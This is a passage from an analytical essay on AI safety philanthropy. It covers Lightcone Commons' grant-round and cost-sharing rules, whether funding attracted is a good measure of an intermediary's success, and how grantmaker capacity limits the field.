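A round begins with a short application in which applicants describe their work, their plans for the money, who is involved and the practical details. They can edit their answers after submitting. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* states that funders, evaluators and direct grantors (people with budgets for quick grants) can see applications by default. Evaluators can also recommend projects that did not apply. For the first round, the platform imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so some founders did not have to write the same answers again.

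Lightcone's staff read every application when it arrives, tag its subject and give it one to five stars. A reader of the launch announcement asked whether these ratings would shift money towards projects the staff prefer. They might, because evaluators no longer have to look at every application. Mowshowitz planned to ignore subjects that didn't interest him, which is sensible with nine minutes per project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made sure that at least one evaluator investigated each application, but under the new rules a two-star project in an unpopular subject may never get that attention.

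Each evaluator then submits a funding order, which sets out how they would distribute money if they were the only funder in the round. They would give to one project until another dollar there would do no more good than a dollar to a second project, then fund both until a third is just as good, and so on. Funders submit orders too, but theirs can include evaluators as well as projects. A funder might reserve the first $500,000 for a favourite charity and let Mowshowitz decide where the next $1 million goes.

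Habryka estimates that a funder who brings a trusted evaluator could finish in two or three hours. Choosing between unfamiliar evaluators would take about 10 hours, and choosing projects directly would take about 50. An evaluator needs at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and another 20 to 30 in each round.

When two funders support the same project or evaluator, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets for the round. No funder or evaluator can veto someone else's grant. Habryka wants people with very different worldviews to be able to jointly fund the projects they agree on, and a veto would give each of them power over the rest. The drawback is that a funder who considers a project dangerous can only argue against it. Lightcone can refuse to send a grant through its own nonprofit or company, but the funder can still pay the project directly.

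At the end of the round, each funder confirms a total and a funding order. If one makes a change, the others may make changes in response. The round closes only when all funders have approved their own grants, and they then have two months to pay. A funder who fails to pay can never take part again, and Lightcone promises to look for a replacement.

On top of their grants, funders pay 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose recommendations they follow, with discounts for large funders. A funder with $2 million would pay up to $100,000, much less than hiring an experienced grantmaker for a year would cost. A funder with $10 million would pay $500,000 at the full rate, enough to hire two or three people, so large funders have little reason to pay that rate.

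The 2% fee pays evaluators well if funders trust them. An evaluator who directs $3 million earns $60,000, or about $750 an hour if they spend 80 hours on a first round. The fee is the same for good and poor grants, so it rewards evaluators for being persuasive. Other evaluators can read and criticise most of the recommendations, which should help, but it may take years to find out whose grants worked.

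Direct grantors fund projects that can't wait for the next round. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the project then wins $50,000 in the next round, the first $10,000 of the award goes back to the grantor's budget and the project receives the other $40,000. If the project wins nothing, the grantor has $10,000 less for other projects, unless the funder behind the budget decides to top it up. A grantor who predicts the evaluators' choices well can use the same money repeatedly. This arrangement encourages grantors to act quickly, but discourages them from supporting projects that the evaluators are unlikely to understand.

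An applicant who missed the first deadline by a day, on 24 August, faced a five-month wait for the next round's decisions. Habryka told a reader that only the first round would close so early and that later decisions should take about two months on average. He hopes to introduce monthly rounds in 2027, which would cut the average to two or three weeks.

### Splitting one grant

Suppose funder X has $6 million in a round and would give a project up to $400,000. Funder Y has $2 million and would give up to $600,000. Both want to pay for the first $400,000, and X's budget is three times as large, so X pays $300,000 of it and Y pays $100,000. Only Y wants to pay for the next $200,000. Each therefore gives $300,000, and the project gets $600,000.

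The result depends on what each funder reveals.

| What the funders reveal | X pays | Y pays | Project gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both state their true limits | $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| X hides its interest | $0 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| X claims a limit of $200,000 | $150,000 | $450,000 | $600,000 |
| Y hides its interest | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Both hide their interest | $0 | $0 | $0 |

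X is more tempted to hide its interest. If it does, it saves $300,000 and the project still gets as much as before, all of it from Y. If Y hides its interest instead, it also saves $300,000, but the project gets $200,000 less than Y thinks it should have. If both hide their interest, the project gets nothing, as in the waiting game at the start.

X can also save money without lying about the project. If it brings only $2 million to the round and gives away the other $4 million elsewhere, the two funders split the first $400,000 equally. X then pays $200,000 and Y pays $400,000. This matters because the largest donors give most of their money through other channels. Moskovitz expected to put about $5 million into the first round, and the Long-Term Future Fund about $2 million. With those budgets, Moskovitz would pay $500,000 of a $700,000 grant and the Fund would pay $200,000, although Moskovitz's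 other giving runs to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The rule is fair relative to what each funder brings to the round, which can be very different from what each can afford.

Several things discourage a funder from hiding its interest. By default, all funders and other evaluators can see an evaluator's funding order, so X can't easily follow an evaluator on everything except the one project Y is likely to pay for. Evaluators have to rank projects as if nobody else were giving, and they don't know in advance how much money will follow their advice. If X withdraws its support shortly before the end, Y gets a chance to respond. Y might cut its own offer to $300,000 and leave X to decide whether it wants the project to go without the rest.

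The same funders will also meet again within months. Mowshowitz thinks a funder could game the system somewhat, but only in ways others would notice, and reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund shuts out people who try. The risk of being noticed and shut out is probably the strongest restraint while the group is small. It will weaken if dozens of newly rich donors join for a round or two each, because they will have no reputation to lose and nobody will know their usual preferences.

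Openness can also help a funder who wants to cheat. In the waiting game, X risked getting no project because it didn't know whether Y would pay. On a platform where X can see how the costs would be split under different choices, it can check that Y will cover the whole $600,000 before reducing its own offer. Cheating is particularly hard to prove when a funder only moderately understates how much it values a project. If X has always given similar projects $400,000 and now offers $200,000, it may be cheating, or it may have read the application and liked it less.

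When X pays its $300,000 under honest cost-sharing, Y has $300,000 left to spend on something else, possibly a project that X thinks is harmful. X may therefore indirectly help to fund work it opposes, even though its own money goes only where it wants. Most funders will accept this because the other funder's share frees up their money too, but a funder who thinks another's favourite projects are dangerous might reasonably refuse to share costs with it at all. Lightcone Commons describes its rule as "good enough" rather than perfect, which seems right for funders who broadly trust each other.

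### Conditional pledges

A funder can also reduce the risk of paying alone by making its offer conditional. X might promise $300,000 if Y gives the same. Y must then either pay half of the $600,000 or lose X's contribution.

Tallinn set such a condition for Lightcone Commons' whole first round, pledging $10 million if other funders put in $10 million. At the launch, Habryka listed about $14.3 million from others. Moskovitz expected to give $5 million, two anonymous donors at least $5 million between them, and the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund about $2 million each. The remaining $300,000 came from two individuals.

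With those amounts, Moskovitz was the only other funder whose departure alone could have broken the condition. If he had left and nobody had filled the gap, the rest would have been $700,000 short. Tallinn could then have withdrawn too, and the round would have shrunk by $15 million, from $24.3 million to $9.3 million. That gave Moskovitz a strong reason to stay, but it also made the round depend heavily on two people.

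A condition influences others only if they believe the funder would withhold the money. Tallinn's condition was believable because the $10 million could have gone to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds instead. For the same reason, the other funders shouldn't count the $10 million as new giving that they caused. Their money probably had more effect on which evaluators and rules would govern Tallinn's grants than on how much he gave.

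The Survival and Flourishing Fund also offers individual projects conditional money through matching pledges, in which a funder promises to match outside donations at a stated rate, up to a limit. Lightcone Commons asks evaluators to weigh these pledges like any other evidence about a grant's value. A reader who had used a matching pledge in the Survival and Flourishing Fund welcomed the change, because funders would often have given the matching money anyway. The same reader noticed that one donor's money could match itself. For example, if a project used a Coefficient grant to unlock a matching pledge from Moskovitz, much of the money on both sides would be Moskovitz's.

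Moskovitz planned to increase his $5 million offer to $10 million over the first year if the first round went well. This condition puts pressure on the platform to perform rather than on other donors to join, as Tallinn's does.

### The first rounds

Lightcone Commons was due to announce its first recommendations on 23 October 2026, and by November it had reported on its website that the round's grants were settled. At the start of November, Manifund estimated the grants awarded at $45 million, nearly twice the $24.3 million on Habryka's list, so Tallinn's condition was very probably met by a wide margin. Funders who confirmed their grants around 23 October had until late December to pay, so some projects may still be waiting for their money.

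At the full rates, a $45 million round would bring the platform $1.35 million and the evaluators up to $900,000. If the seven evaluators Habryka named for the round had directed all the money, they would have earned almost $130,000 each on average. The true figure is probably lower, because large funders pay reduced fees and some funders choose projects themselves.

Smaller funders with special interests have also started to use the platform. Max Harms runs a fund for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) announced $48,000 in prizes and also planned to make very small grants through Lightcone Commons. A fund of that size could hardly justify running its own application system. Lightcone Commons also has a themed application page, *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, sponsored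 by the nonprofit Ought. Applications made there also enter the standard round, so applicants can reach a specialised funder without giving up the chance of money from other funders.

The $1 million round at grantmaking.ai served people whom the larger funders often miss. It offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for purposes such as changing careers or exploring an idea, and individuals needed no legal entity. Ryan Kidd of MATS, the researcher Gavin Leech and the trader Marcus Abramovitch reviewed the applications, and Manifund handled the payments, according to Manifund's *grantmaking ai*. The organisers set aside $100,000 for the people who wrote the best comments to give out as grants. The remaining $900,000 was enough for between 18 and 180 grants, depending on their size.

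The round had no formal way of dividing a grant between funders. That mattered less than it would for a $10 million organisation, since one donor can easily pay for a whole $30,000 grant. An answer to one prospective applicant suggested that there was more money than great applications, and that somebody would probably fund a good one in full. If so, a better rule for splitting costs would have made little difference.

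The organisers aimed to decide by 28 July and hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the first round went well. The grants will take longer to judge, because someone who received six months' income in August to try out a new career won't finish until early 2027.

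## Whether funding attracted is a good measure of success

When a grant round closes, it is too early to know whether the projects will work, but the money they raised is easy to add up. An intermediary that has to report to its own donors will naturally quote that total. If it spent $1 million and the projects it launched raised $10 million, it can claim that ten dollars were raised for every dollar it spent.

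The money an intermediary raises for itself is a cost in this comparison, because it pays for salaries and events. Only the money that goes to the projects comes close to being a result. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported both Atlas Computing and Earendil, the company that took over Atlas's hardware project. Its grants to Atlas count as costs, and its grant to Earendil counts as money attracted. Organisations can easily confuse the two. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs donations mainly to health programmes in poor countries, used to include its own operating expenses in its total for "funds directed", but stopped doing so in its *Metrics Report 2024*.

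### The case for counting money

Funding is good evidence of a project's merit if the funders know enough to tell good projects from bad ones, decide independently, risk their own money, and have nothing equally good to fund instead.

Investors in start-ups come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Someone who keeps backing bad companies loses money and has less to invest, so over time the people making the decisions are those who have chosen well before. If donors behaved the same way, a $10 million grant would be a serious endorsement.

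The amount raised is also known within months, and an organisation can't easily invent a grant because the funder has its own records. Results in AI safety may take years to appear, and nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. In a comment on Manifund, Ryan Kidd of MATS said he wanted more public analysis of what AI safety organisations achieve and knew of very little. Without such analysis, the amount raised may be the only number a donor has for comparing two organisations.

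### How well experts can judge proposals

The best evidence on whether funders can recognise good projects comes from medical research. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) compared reviewers' scores for more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made between 1980 and 2008 with the publications and citations that followed. With the field, the year and the applicant's record and institution held constant, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, so reviewers evidently learn something from a proposal that the applicant's CV doesn't show.

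Fang and colleagues (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They looked only at the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. Using them to pick the more productive of two grants would give the right answer about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

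The two findings are compatible, because an average difference can be clear across 100,000 grants and still be too small to help anyone choose between two strong proposals. Neither analysis covers rejected applications, so neither can measure how well reviewers weed out bad ones, though Fang and colleagues note general agreement that reviewers can recognise serious flaws. Citations are also a rough measure of a medical grant's value.

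If AI safety funders are about as good at judging projects as NIH reviewers, a grant from one of them is some evidence that a project has no obvious flaw, but raising $10 million rather than $5 million is little evidence that a project is better. The funders may well be worse than NIH reviewers. A reviewer of cancer research can draw on decades of similar projects, but a grantmaker considering a new organisation to protect model weights has few earlier cases to learn from.

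A funder's refusal can also be misleading. Manifund has observed that Coefficient Giving, under its former name, sometimes saw an opportunity but couldn't fund it because of the risk to its reputation, and at other times lacked information or was wrong. Manifund has an interest in this argument, since it asks donors to support an alternative. But any funder that gives away hundreds of millions of dollars has to think about its reputation, and an intermediary with politically awkward projects will raise less for reasons unrelated to their quality.

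### Whether funders choose independently

Suppose that half of all projects are good, and that each funder approves 70% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. One approval raises the chance that a project is good from 50% to 70%, and three independent approvals raise it to 93%. If the second and third funders copy the first, the chance stays at 70%, although the project may have raised three times as much money.

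Independent judgement is particularly valuable when the judges differ. *Wisdom or Madness?* (Mollick and Nanda, 2016) compared the crowd on the fundraising site Kickstarter with theatre experts. According to *Experts vs. Crowds* (Roberto, 2014), the sample was 120 theatre projects that each sought at least $10,000. Sixty had missed their target, 40 had just reached it and 20 had exceeded it. Thirty experts then evaluated the projects.

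The crowd and the experts agreed more than one might expect. Where they disagreed, the crowd was usually more willing to fund the project, and Mollick and Nanda found no difference in results between projects that only the crowd would fund and projects that both would fund. The crowd had therefore found good projects that the experts would have missed. This only partly applies to AI safety, because people who back a play on Kickstarter may well go to see it, whereas AI safety donors rarely use what they pay for. The comparison also covers only projects that the crowd had funded, so it can't show whether the experts would have funded good projects that the crowd rejected.

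AI safety has few large funders, and they are not very independent of one another. Dustin Moskovitz is the main funder behind Coefficient Giving, and in 2026 he also joined Jaan Tallinn in funding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and Lightcone Commons. Different people recommend the grants for each, which makes the decisions more independent, but many of them know each other and read the same assessments. A project funded by all three has persuaded several people but has not passed three independent tests.

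Past grants also influence later ones. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch programme that gives €250,000 grants to researchers who recently finished a doctorate. The programme ranks applicants by score and funds everyone above a fixed line. Applicants just above and just below the line are almost equally good, so any large difference between them afterwards is probably due to the grant.

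| Outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the programme's mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won that grant | 10% | 26% |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the original grant. Yet Bol and colleagues found no jump at the funding cutoff in publications, citations or a combined index of the two, so the winners don't seem to have earned the extra money by producing more research.

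Part of the gap arose because narrow losers were less likely to apply for the mid-career grant. Among those who did apply, about 25% of the narrow losers and 44% of the narrow winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and their success rate had stayed the same, about 15% of them would have won the grant instead of 10%. The rest of the gap could reflect reviewers' respect for an earlier prize, or better proposals from people who had more time to write them.

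The Dutch effect is probably unusually large. When other researchers repeated the comparison across 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America, 20% of narrow winners and 18% of narrow losers won later funding. Most of the overall effect arose because winners applied more often, and reviewers showed no clear preference for past winners. Even so, early money can lead to later money without any improvement in the work. An intermediary that wins a first grant for a project may see the project's total funding grow for years and take this as repeated confirmation that the project was a good choice.

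### Whose money is at risk

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz give away their own money, but the people who investigate projects for them mostly don't. A grantmaker who recommends a bad $10 million grant might lose some standing, but only if someone finds out it was bad. Unlike investors, donors give up the same money whether they choose well or badly, and $10 million is a small part of a fortune of several billion.

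Manifund's regrantors have usually spent other people's money too. Many of the best have worked at AI companies and, in Manifund's view, had good judgement but little money. Now that some of them are rich, Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* asks them to fund part of their budgets themselves. A regrantor who puts in $50,000 of savings will probably examine a proposal more carefully, so the grant will be somewhat better evidence that the proposal is good. However, people who spend their own money also follow their own preferences. An employee of an AI company might hesitate to support even a good campaign to regulate that company.

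### What the money would have done otherwise

Even a well-informed, independent funder spending its own money might have funded something just as good if the intermediary had never existed. The value of attracting money therefore depends on what it would otherwise have funded.

Suppose an intermediary attracts *G* dollars to a project. A share *r* of this is new to the field, and the rest would have gone to the field's next best project. Each dollar does *v* units of good in the intermediary's project and *v*₀ in the next best one. The intermediary costs *C* dollars to run, which would also have gone to the next best project. The net value is the good the project does, minus the good lost elsewhere:

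*Gv* − (1 − *r*)*Gv*₀ − *Cv*₀ = *G*(*v* − (1 − *r*)*v*₀) − *Cv*₀.

The formula assumes that the new money would otherwise have done no good. If *v*₀ is 1, the result is measured in dollars' worth of ordinary work in the field. The table shows the net value when an intermediary attracts $10 million and costs $1 million.

| Share of the money that is new to the field | Each dollar does 0.8 as much good as elsewhere | Each dollar does 1.2 times as much |
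|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$3 million | +$1 million |
| 20% | −$1 million | +$3 million |
| 50% | +$2 million | +$6 million |
| 100% | +$7 million | +$11 million |

If 20% of the money is new to the field, the better project gains the field $3 million and the worse one loses it $1 million, though both raised the same sum. Raising more wouldn't reduce the worse project's loss, because each dollar it raises does 0.8 units of good and takes 0.8 units away from other projects. The loss would still be $1 million if it raised $100 million. If each dollar did only 0.7 units of good, raising $100 million instead of $10 million would increase the loss from $2 million to $11 million.

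New money for AI safety can also mean less for other causes. A donor who pays for an AI safety project might otherwise have bought malaria nets. If the new money would have done half as much good elsewhere as it would funding ordinary work in the field, both results in the 20% row fall by $1 million, to −$2 million and +$2 million. The formula also leaves out the value of what the founder would otherwise have done.

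The best argument today for counting funding attracted as success is that the next best use of the money may not be very good. Manifund expects a lot of money from people at Anthropic and OpenAI but sees a lack of good opportunities. If an extra dollar elsewhere does only half as much good as before, *v*₀ falls to 0.5, and the worse project in the 20% row produces a net gain of $3.5 million for the field instead of a $1 million loss. An intermediary that directs idle money to reasonable projects is then useful even if those projects are not outstanding.

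However, funders with plenty of money and few proposals will also approve weaker projects. In the earlier example, if they approved 90% of good projects and 70% of bad ones, one approval would raise the chance that a project is good only from 50% to 56%. Attracting money would do more good than before, but would be much weaker evidence that the project deserved the money.

### Timaeus and Manifund's other grants

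It is hard to credit anyone with attracting money, as the case of Timaeus shows. Timaeus is a research organisation that studies how structure forms inside AI models during training. Richardson reviewed the grant to Timaeus in *What makes a good "regrant"?* as one of Manifund's favourites. In late 2023, four regrantors gave $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and his team, who had not yet received any research funding. Most of it came from Evan Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland at MATS and so knew more about the team than most funders could. Timaeus later raised much more, including $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

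Manifund thinks public comments by Hubinger and Kidd, another of the four, probably helped Timaeus raise money from the fund. Hoogland is "pretty sure" that Manifund's public support played a significant role, but Richardson, who worked for Manifund, thought Timaeus would probably have received the later money anyway. The fund's evaluators would know best, but these accounts don't include their view.

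If there was an 80% chance that the fund would have paid anyway, Manifund could claim credit for 20% of the $500,000, or $100,000. Even this is too much, because the fund would presumably have spent that $100,000 on another project in the field. If Timaeus used the money 50% more effectively than that project would have, the gain was worth $50,000 of the other project's work, a tenth of the $500,000. The months Timaeus gained by starting early may have mattered more, but a count of money attracted doesn't include them.

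Hubinger had seen Hoogland work, and the public comments could have improved the fund's decision by passing on that knowledge. But some readers may have noticed only that a respected researcher had already given money, in which case Timaeus had the same advantage as the Dutch prizewinners. Either way, the $500,000 was not a fully independent confirmation of Hubinger's judgement.

Richardson reviewed two more grants that Manifund liked and three that seemed a poor fit for its programme.

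| Grant | Amount from regrantors | Richardson's view |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, research on how AI models develop | $143,200 | Good: first funding, months earlier |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology | $37,000 | Good: filled a gap that other donors avoided |
| Gavin Leech's review of AI safety research | $9,000 | Good: quick money that drew in others |
| Epoch AI, a pilot for a new AI benchmark | $200,000 | Poor fit: confidential, already well funded, might speed up AI development |
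| AI Frontiers, a site for articles on AI safety | $250,000 | Poor fit: the regrantor led the organisation behind it |
| SaferAI, research on managing AI risk | $100,000 | Poor fit: perhaps growing too fast |

The three poor fits received $550,000 and the three favourites $189,200, so ranking the groups by money would have put the poor fits first. Six grants are weak evidence, especially since Manifund chose them and published the review while raising money for its next round. Richardson also had low confidence in these views. Dan Hendrycks, who made the AI Frontiers grant, objected that the site was only a couple of weeks old, and Adam Gleave still supported the grant to SaferAI.

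Austin Chen added that these three grants weren't necessarily bad. He was concerned about whether Manifund had moved money to projects that wouldn't otherwise have received it. Epoch already had large grants from other funders, and a donor who admired Hendrycks's organisation could have given to it directly. By this standard, $37,000 for ChinaTalk was more impressive, because the newsletter had been running on about $35,000 a year and two people's spare time. It later grew from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers, though good coverage of an increasingly important subject would have attracted some of the new subscribers anyway.

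Leech asked for $8,000 to $17,000 for the review and received $26,000: the $9,000 from regrantors, $5,000 from Coefficient Giving and $12,000 from other donors. The published review drew about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous year's, and the policy version planned for the higher budget never appeared. The spare money went towards the next edition. Richardson would still have endorsed the grant, reasonably, since a reference work can be useful without being popular. But judged only by the money it raised, the project would have looked like an even greater success, because it received more than 150% of its highest target.

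### "Money moved" and double counting

Charity evaluators have tried to count the donations they influence for much longer than AI safety organisations have. For years, GiveWell's main figure was "money moved", the total given to charities because of its influence. GiveWell dropped the figure because it was hard to produce and to keep consistent from year to year, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*.

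Timing was one difficulty, because a donor might give GiveWell a large sum in one year that it passed on in the next, and the sum could reasonably be counted in either. An internal GiveWell paper put money moved in 2019 at $152 million and money raised at $179 million. GiveWell now reports the money it raises separately from the money it directs to programmes. In 2023 it raised $355 million but directed $197 million, partly because it had decided to spread its grants over a longer period. In 2025 it raised $616 million and directed $427 million, with operating costs of $23 million.

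It is also hard to know who influenced a gift. When a donor reads GiveWell's research and then gives directly to a charity, GiveWell may never find out. It cut back its tracking of such gifts in 2025 because it considered the totals "somewhat unreliable". In 2024 it identified another $45 million that other organisations had given because of its research, but left this out of its total because it hadn't specifically recommended those donations and some went to programmes below its standard for cost-effectiveness. An AI safety intermediary could likewise refuse to count money that its work had drawn to projects it wouldn't recommend.

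Two organisations can also count the same gift. The Life You Can Save, another charity that recommends charities, persuades some people to give through GiveWell. Its *Money Moved 2024* (2025) and *Money Moved 2025* (2026) exclude these gifts, on the assumption that GiveWell played a major role in them. GiveWell's *Metrics Report* for 2017 excluded gifts made through The Life You Can Save from its headline figure, because GiveWell's research was only one influence on the recommendations. If donors add the two organisations' figures together, these exclusions can leave some gifts out of the total, which is a safer error than counting them twice.

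Organisations sometimes count half the value of gifts they influenced. In 2020 GiveWell included $3 million of about $6 million in gifts where its research had played an important role. The Life You Can Save's *Money Moved 2022* (2023) counted half the value of donors' gifts in a matching campaign, but all of the matching money, because the organisation considered its work necessary for the campaign. Half is an arbitrary share, though probably closer to the truth than all or nothing. GiveWell usually waits at least six months after the year ends to publish its figures, partly so that it can compare its records with other organisations' and remove duplicates.

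Several AI safety organisations can count the same money, just as they can count the same founders. If Atlas, MATS, BlueDot and Longview all helped a project win $10 million and each reports the full amount, their reports will add up to $40 million.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the credit so that the shares add up to the total. It averages what each organisation would add over every order in which they could have joined. Suppose only Atlas and Longview were involved and the grant needed both. The first to join would add nothing and the second would add $10 million, so each gets credit for $5 million. If either could have secured the grant alone, the first to join would add $10 million and the second nothing, so each again gets $5 million.

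Dividing the credit prevents double counting, but it doesn't show whether a donor should keep supporting Atlas. Atlas gets the same $5 million of credit whether the whole grant would be lost if it closed or none of it would.

### Atlas Computing's target

Atlas Computing says in the advertisement for its founder programme that it is "not looking to maximize follow-on funding" and wants "people the field builds around". But it also sets each founder a target of around $10 million for their first grant.

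The two statements can fit together. A target is different from a maximum, and protecting AI systems from hostile states may well cost $10 million. Atlas would also be pleased if a founder became a grantmaker in the field, or an adviser and recruiter for later founders. Neither would bring in a grant for a new organisation, so Atlas would count these people as failures if it judged itself only by money attracted.

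Still, a number in an advertisement affects behaviour. Suppose a founder's plan needs $3.2 million, and each of those dollars would do 1.5 times as much good as a dollar elsewhere. To reach $10 million, the founder adds a second office, a conference and a larger research team, on which each dollar does 0.6 times as much good. As before, 20% of the money is new to the field and Atlas's costs are $1 million.

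| | The plan as needed | The plan stretched to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Money attracted | $3.2 million | $10 million |
| Good done by the project | $4.8 million | $8.88 million |
| Good lost elsewhere | $2.56 million | $8 million |
| Cost of the intermediary | $1 million | $1 million |
| Net value | +$1.24 million | −$0.12 million |

The stretched plan attracts three times as much money but produces a small loss instead of a gain. This can happen even when the founder is honest, because almost any plan has a larger version that sounds reasonable. A careful funder might cut the extra items, but one who shares the ambition for large projects might not.

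Atlas could avoid the problem by asking each founder for the smallest budget that would reach the first important milestone, and judging the programme by whether the project reached it. The $10 million would then be Atlas's estimate of what a typical project would cost, and a founder who needed $3 million would have no reason to ask for more.

### A scorecard

Money attracted is worth reporting, provided it sits beside measures with different weaknesses. Four others would cost little to collect.

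| Measure | What it misses | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Users who adopt the result | Research that has no users yet, and whether adoption reduces any risk | Count free trials as adoption, or choose users who are friends |
| Leaders still in place after two years | Whether the project is worth leading | Pay leaders to stay, or put off replacing a bad one |
| Projects stopped early | Good projects that gave up too soon | Start weak projects in order to stop them, or call a failure a change of direction |
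| Funders' estimates of what they would otherwise have done | Effects on the founder's career and on other funders | Ask only grateful funders, or ask after the project has succeeded |

Adoption is the measure closest to the purpose of most of these projects. A company may try a method for detecting tampering as a favour to the project, but if it still runs the method a year later on models it sells, it has probably found it useful. An intermediary should therefore wait before counting users, and let somebody else ask them. Adoption would be an unfair measure for Timaeus, whose first grant was meant to find out whether a line of research was worth pursuing. For that kind of project, the nearest equivalent is whether outside researchers have taken up the work.

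Whether an organisation keeps the same leader for two years is easy to check, and it matters when founders hold the relationships with users. It is a poor measure for a small intermediary, because if Atlas launches three organisations, one resignation lowers its score from 100% to 67%. The measure should also include the reasons leaders left, since a founder who hands over to a more experienced chief executive may have done what the organisation needed. Earendil took over Atlas's project in March 2025, so the first meaningful check is due in March 2027.

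Few organisations boast about projects they have stopped, but stopping a project can save a lot of money. If a funder has promised $3.2 million and the founder finds after spending the first $800,000 that no company will use the product, closing the project leaves $2.4 million for something else. Judging an intermediary by the money it attracts rewards it for keeping such a project going. It would be better to report how much each project had spent when it closed and what its founder had learned. An intermediary that has launched 20 projects and stopped none is more likely to be reluctant to admit mistakes than very good at choosing projects.

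An intermediary could estimate the missing number in the formula by asking funders, before they decide on a grant, what they would do with the money if the project didn't exist. A funder might reply that it would give 50% to other AI safety projects immediately, keep 30% for later projects in the field, and give 20% to other causes. The share of new money would then be 20%. But funders may answer carelessly or flatter an intermediary they like, and they can't always predict their own behaviour.

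Occasionally a founder withdraws after a funder has set money aside for the project. The intermediary can ask the funder a year later where that money went, to check where funding goes when a project doesn't happen. A few such cases would be better evidence than a long list of estimates.

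## When the intermediary becomes the bottleneck

A hub that serves founders and funders well attracts more of both, and eventually it receives more proposals than its staff can read. By then many founders have nowhere else to go, because both groups have come to rely on the hub to find each other.

### Why a busy hub slows down so suddenly

Suppose a hub can decide 10 cases a month, cases arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. In the standard queueing model, the average time from application to decision is 1/(10 − monthly arrivals) months.

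| Cases arriving each month | Average time to a decision | Cases open at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 months | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 months | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 months | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 months | 99 |

Going from 5 arrivals to 8 adds about nine days to the average time, while going from 9.5 to 9.9, a 4% increase, adds eight months. The delay comes from randomness, because a hub can't save the spare hours of a quiet week for a busy one. If every case took the same time, the average at 9.5 arrivals would fall from two months to about one. Above 10 arrivals, the backlog keeps growing.

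These are long-run averages, and at 9.9 arrivals a new hub would take many years to build up the full backlog. But they explain why the number of applications gives a manager so little warning. The number of open cases and the time recent applicants have waited are better signs.

A little spare capacity can shorten waits considerably. With 9.9 cases arriving a month, raising monthly capacity from 10 cases to 11 cuts the average wait from ten months to less than one. Donors may dislike paying for staff who are sometimes idle, so a hub may try to work faster instead. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and investigations are shorter, so each grant gets less scrutiny.

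Published decision times let founders know before applying roughly how long they will wait. According to Manifund, BlueDot posts running averages of five days for its smallest grants and 12 days for career grants. Coefficient promises decisions within three months on two of its open calls. The Transformative AI Fund states six to eight weeks but warns that it is currently slower. Publishing an average takes almost no effort, but a hub can improve its average by quickly rejecting anything difficult. It should therefore also publish the share of applications it funds and how long its slowest tenth of decisions take.

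### How many people make the grants

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Adding programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs raised the total to between 70 and 90. Yet Manifund's staff figures for November add up to about 140.

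Most of the difference comes from which staff are counted. Manifund's figure of 75 for Coefficient includes a share of its operations, communications and partnerships staff, while 43 people work on its AI grant teams. The figure of 18 for Longview is about half of the organisation, and 10 people work in its AI programme. Using the narrower figures reduces the total to 100. That still includes 33 people at Macroscopic, Astralis and the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds, many of whom don't judge applications. Leaving out all 33 would give 67. A range of 67 to 100 fits Hazell's wider count fairly well, particularly given eight months of hiring.

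Part-time evaluators add little working time, even when there are many of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had twelve in 2026, and at 30 hours each they would have supplied nine weeks of one person's full-time work. If the field gives away $1.85 billion this year, 67 to 100 people will direct roughly $19 million to $28 million each, on average.

The best evidence that a shortage of staff has limited the field's giving comes from Coefficient's technical team. Mendel (2025), in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, reports that the team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and was on course for over $140 million in 2025, after its headcount had tripled. The team thought the impact of each dollar had stayed about the same, whereas it should have fallen if good projects had been running out. But the team was judging its own recent grants in a post meant to attract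 applicants, so this is weaker evidence than an outside review would be.

Coefficient's funding has since grown faster than its staff could have. Its commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million. The growth has come partly from larger grants. Coefficient's main AI fund lists 189 grants for 2025, averaging $1.7 million, and 75 for 2026 by mid-October, averaging $3.2 million. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that Coefficient is making fewer and much larger grants, which does little for a founder who needs $200,000.

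Hiring more grantmakers is difficult. When Coefficient offered Mendel the job, no other candidate was left. Coefficient wants people who could succeed as researchers, but most of them would rather do research. Mendel accepts that keeping the standard so high may be a mistake. In September Coefficient still named staff time as its main constraint and said it was hiring aggressively, but by mid-October its careers page listed no open roles. It may have been between hiring rounds.

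### Whether good projects are scarce too

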